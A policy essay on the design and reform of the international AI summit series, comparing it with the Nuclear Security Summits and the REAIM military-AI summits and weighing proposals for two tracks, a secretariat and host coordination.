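President Barack Obama started an earlier series of summits to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. In Prague in 2009 he set the goal of securing all vulnerable material worldwide within four years. The following April, 47 governments, including the United States, met in Washington. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016, with about 50 countries each time. India, Pakistan and Israel took part although they have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran and North Korea were not invited.

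Each summit adopted a general communiqué by consensus. Most of the practical results came from national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts". In 2010, for example, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, before the next summit. It sent the last of the uranium to Russia in March 2012, days before leaders met in Seoul. The Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American groups, counted 67 pledges by 30 countries in 2010 and judged about 80 percent of them complete two years later.

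From 2012, subsets of states also signed joint statements, known as "gift baskets", on particular subjects. In 2014, 35 countries promised to put the IAEA's nonbinding security recommendations into their national rules and to accept outside reviews. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign. Because the communiqué required consensus, any one of them could have kept the promise out of it, but they could not stop the others from making it separately.

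Obama said in 2016 that governments had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium at over 50 facilities in 30 countries. The nuclear security summits deserve only part of the credit, because the United States had been paying to remove such material for years before 2010 and some pledges repeated existing plans. But a leader who expected to be asked about a pledge at the next summit had a reason to finish on time, and the date of Ukraine's last shipment suggests that this mattered. The summits also encouraged countries to ratify a 2005 amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material, and the amendment came into force in May 2016, a month after the last summit.

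The Nuclear Security Summits ended partly because they depended on Obama, who was about to leave office. Russia had also withdrawn, boycotting the 2016 summit after its relations with the West collapsed over Ukraine. It objected to a select group of states trying to direct the work of organisations such as the IAEA. The remaining governments prepared for the end of the series by writing action plans for five existing bodies, including the UN, the IAEA and Interpol, and setting up a contact group of senior officials. In 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reported that progress on nuclear security had slowed significantly. This may mean that the summits had been useful, or only that governments had dealt with the easiest material first.

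AI summits could copy the practice of asking every government to bring a pledge and report on it at the next summit. The company commitments from Seoul were similar, with a deadline at the following summit. But AI has nothing as easy to count as kilograms of uranium, and no established agency that could take over if hosts lost interest.

### The summits on military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are closer in form to the AI summit series, because they also produce non-binding texts that participants can choose to sign.

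| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | No | No |

The Hague text asked governments in general terms to use military AI responsibly and to develop national policies. The Seoul text was more specific about risk assessments and human control, including over the use of nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text had 20 principles, such as clear chains of command, testing, and operator training. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it.

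Support therefore fell as the texts became more detailed, which fits the usual trade-off between depth and participation. But politics also changed, as the Biden administration endorsed the first two texts and the Trump administration rejected the third. Some delegates in Spain said that tension between Washington and Europe had made other governments hesitate. At the general AI summits, support rose instead, with both powers signing in New Delhi once the text committed them to very little.

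REAIM has had a clearer effect at the UN. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, which organised the first summit together, took a resolution on military AI to the General Assembly, where the First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2. Only Russia and North Korea voted against. Russia, which the Dutch had not invited to The Hague, could not block the resolution. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and a follow-up in 2025 arranged informal meetings in Geneva for 2026. Neither resolution restricts any weapon, but they gave military AI a place on the UN's agenda that does not depend on anyone offering to host a fourth summit.

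### Proposals for reform

Velasco, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposed narrowing the AI summits to a forum mainly about the most advanced AI, with companies and civil society taking part alongside governments and an agenda tied to the work of the safety institutes. She feared that without this focus, ministers and chief executives would skip the summits for the G7, Davos and other events. A steady subject would also help a less wealthy host continue where the previous one stopped. She suggested setting goals for three to five years and keeping the same working groups from one summit to the next.

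She also argued that a forum of states such as the G7 could not have produced the Seoul company commitments. That is slightly overstated, since companies also report under the G7's Hiroshima code, but only the Seoul commitments included a Chinese developer.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out a fuller design for the summits. Its thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio, several researchers at Chinese institutes and two at Google DeepMind. Not all the authors endorse every recommendation.

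Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks. The first would deal with governing advanced AI, with members chosen by criteria such as technical capability, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent or AI regulation. They suggest fifteen countries and the European Union, which is the Seoul leaders' group plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. This would fill the most obvious gap in the Seoul group. Leading companies would also join, perhaps as observers. The second track would be open to many more countries and discuss how AI can serve the public. Velasco and colleagues think a small group can reach agreements that a large one would weaken, but that the large group is needed to give more countries a fair hearing.

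They also want a small permanent team, because records and experience can be lost whenever the host changes. They rejected a full secretariat for now because it would be expensive and governments would have to agree on where to put it. For example, China might not trust one at the OECD because China is not a member.

A committee from the first track would set that track's agenda over several years, and each host would choose the subjects for the second track. Prospective hosts would bid two years ahead, and the previous, current and next hosts would work together. Officials and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises and respond to new developments in AI.

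By July 2026 little of this had happened. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026) found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. The paper argued again for two tracks, a lasting secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Narrower purpose | Not adopted; Geneva will cover prosperity as well as safe use |
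| Two tracks | Not adopted |
| Lasting secretariat | Not adopted |
| Hosts chosen two years ahead | Partly; the Emirates' plan to host in 2028 became public in February 2026 |
| Coordinated agendas | Only informal contact between hosts |
| Annual summits with technical meetings between them | Not adopted; the gap before Geneva is 16 months |

Contact between hosts is the most promising change. Switzerland prepared its offer closely with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), and it expects to work with the Emirates on the Geneva summit. President Parmelin promised in October to ensure continuity between the Indian and Swiss summits "and beyond", according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). This cooperation resembles the three-host arrangement the Oxford group recommended, but without a shared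 agenda.

Switzerland is also holding preparatory events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. These events are public consultations, so they will not serve as technical meetings between officials. A Swiss consultation in the spring, based on a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions, did produce calls for a credible follow-up mechanism and a transparent choice of participants (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026)).

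Outside groups have started doing part of a secretariat's job. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* says the non-profit will track past and future summit commitments. An earlier civil society tracker found that six companies had fully met the Seoul commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Such groups can read what companies publish, but they can't require governments to answer their questions.

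### Objections and replies

Two tracks would bring back the exclusion that the wider summits were meant to end. The Oxford group's suggested members include no African or Latin American country, not even Kenya, which helped found the network of institutes. Switzerland, the next host, may also dislike the idea. In New Delhi, President Parmelin urged smaller countries to organise so that a few major powers do not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

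The proposed criteria would be open to review, so countries could qualify later, and everyone else would still have the second track. A seat at a large summit also gives a government little influence if the host writes the text. The restriction seems reasonable when the members are discussing limits on their own developers, but it is much harder to defend when they are writing rules on incident reports, which need contributions from everywhere. Reserving a few seats for countries that are exposed to AI risks but have no AI industry, similar to those Eckersley proposed for climate talks, would meet part of the objection with only modest drawbacks.

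A secretariat might also duplicate the work of the UN, which now has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI. At the first Dialogue, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to the research institute IISD. These priorities overlap heavily with the summits' subjects. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador helping to prepare the Geneva summit, said in New Delhi that Switzerland would try not to duplicate processes that already work, and that no single institution could govern AI (Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*).

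The objection is strong against a large secretariat but much weaker if a small team only tracks summit promises and asks what happened to them. The UN does not do this for the summits, and the American government, which rejects the UN's role in AI, would be unlikely to answer if it did. Funding is a more practical difficulty, because even a small permanent team would need governments willing to pay for it every year. Switzerland is looking for sponsors for the Geneva summit, which it expects to cost about 6 million francs.

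The most serious objection to adding more structure is that rivals may keep attending because the summits are informal. China and the United States have each declined to sign at one summit and signed at the next, without having to leave an organisation or explain a broken obligation. A government that says it totally rejects global governance of AI might well stay away from anything with a secretariat and membership rules. The Oxford group accepts that this is a risk, so it recommends adding structure gradually.

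The other two series suggest that informality helps less than this argument implies. Russia left the Nuclear Security Summits, and the United States and China both declined to endorse the last REAIM text, although none of these texts was binding. Governments seem to respond mainly to their relations with one another and to what they would be agreeing to. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and its past, current and next hosts work together without a permanent secretariat. A similar arrangement for the AI summits, with a public record of earlier promises, would probably not drive any government away. A formal first track with fixed members is riskier and would be worth the risk only if both Washington and Beijing were ready to use it.
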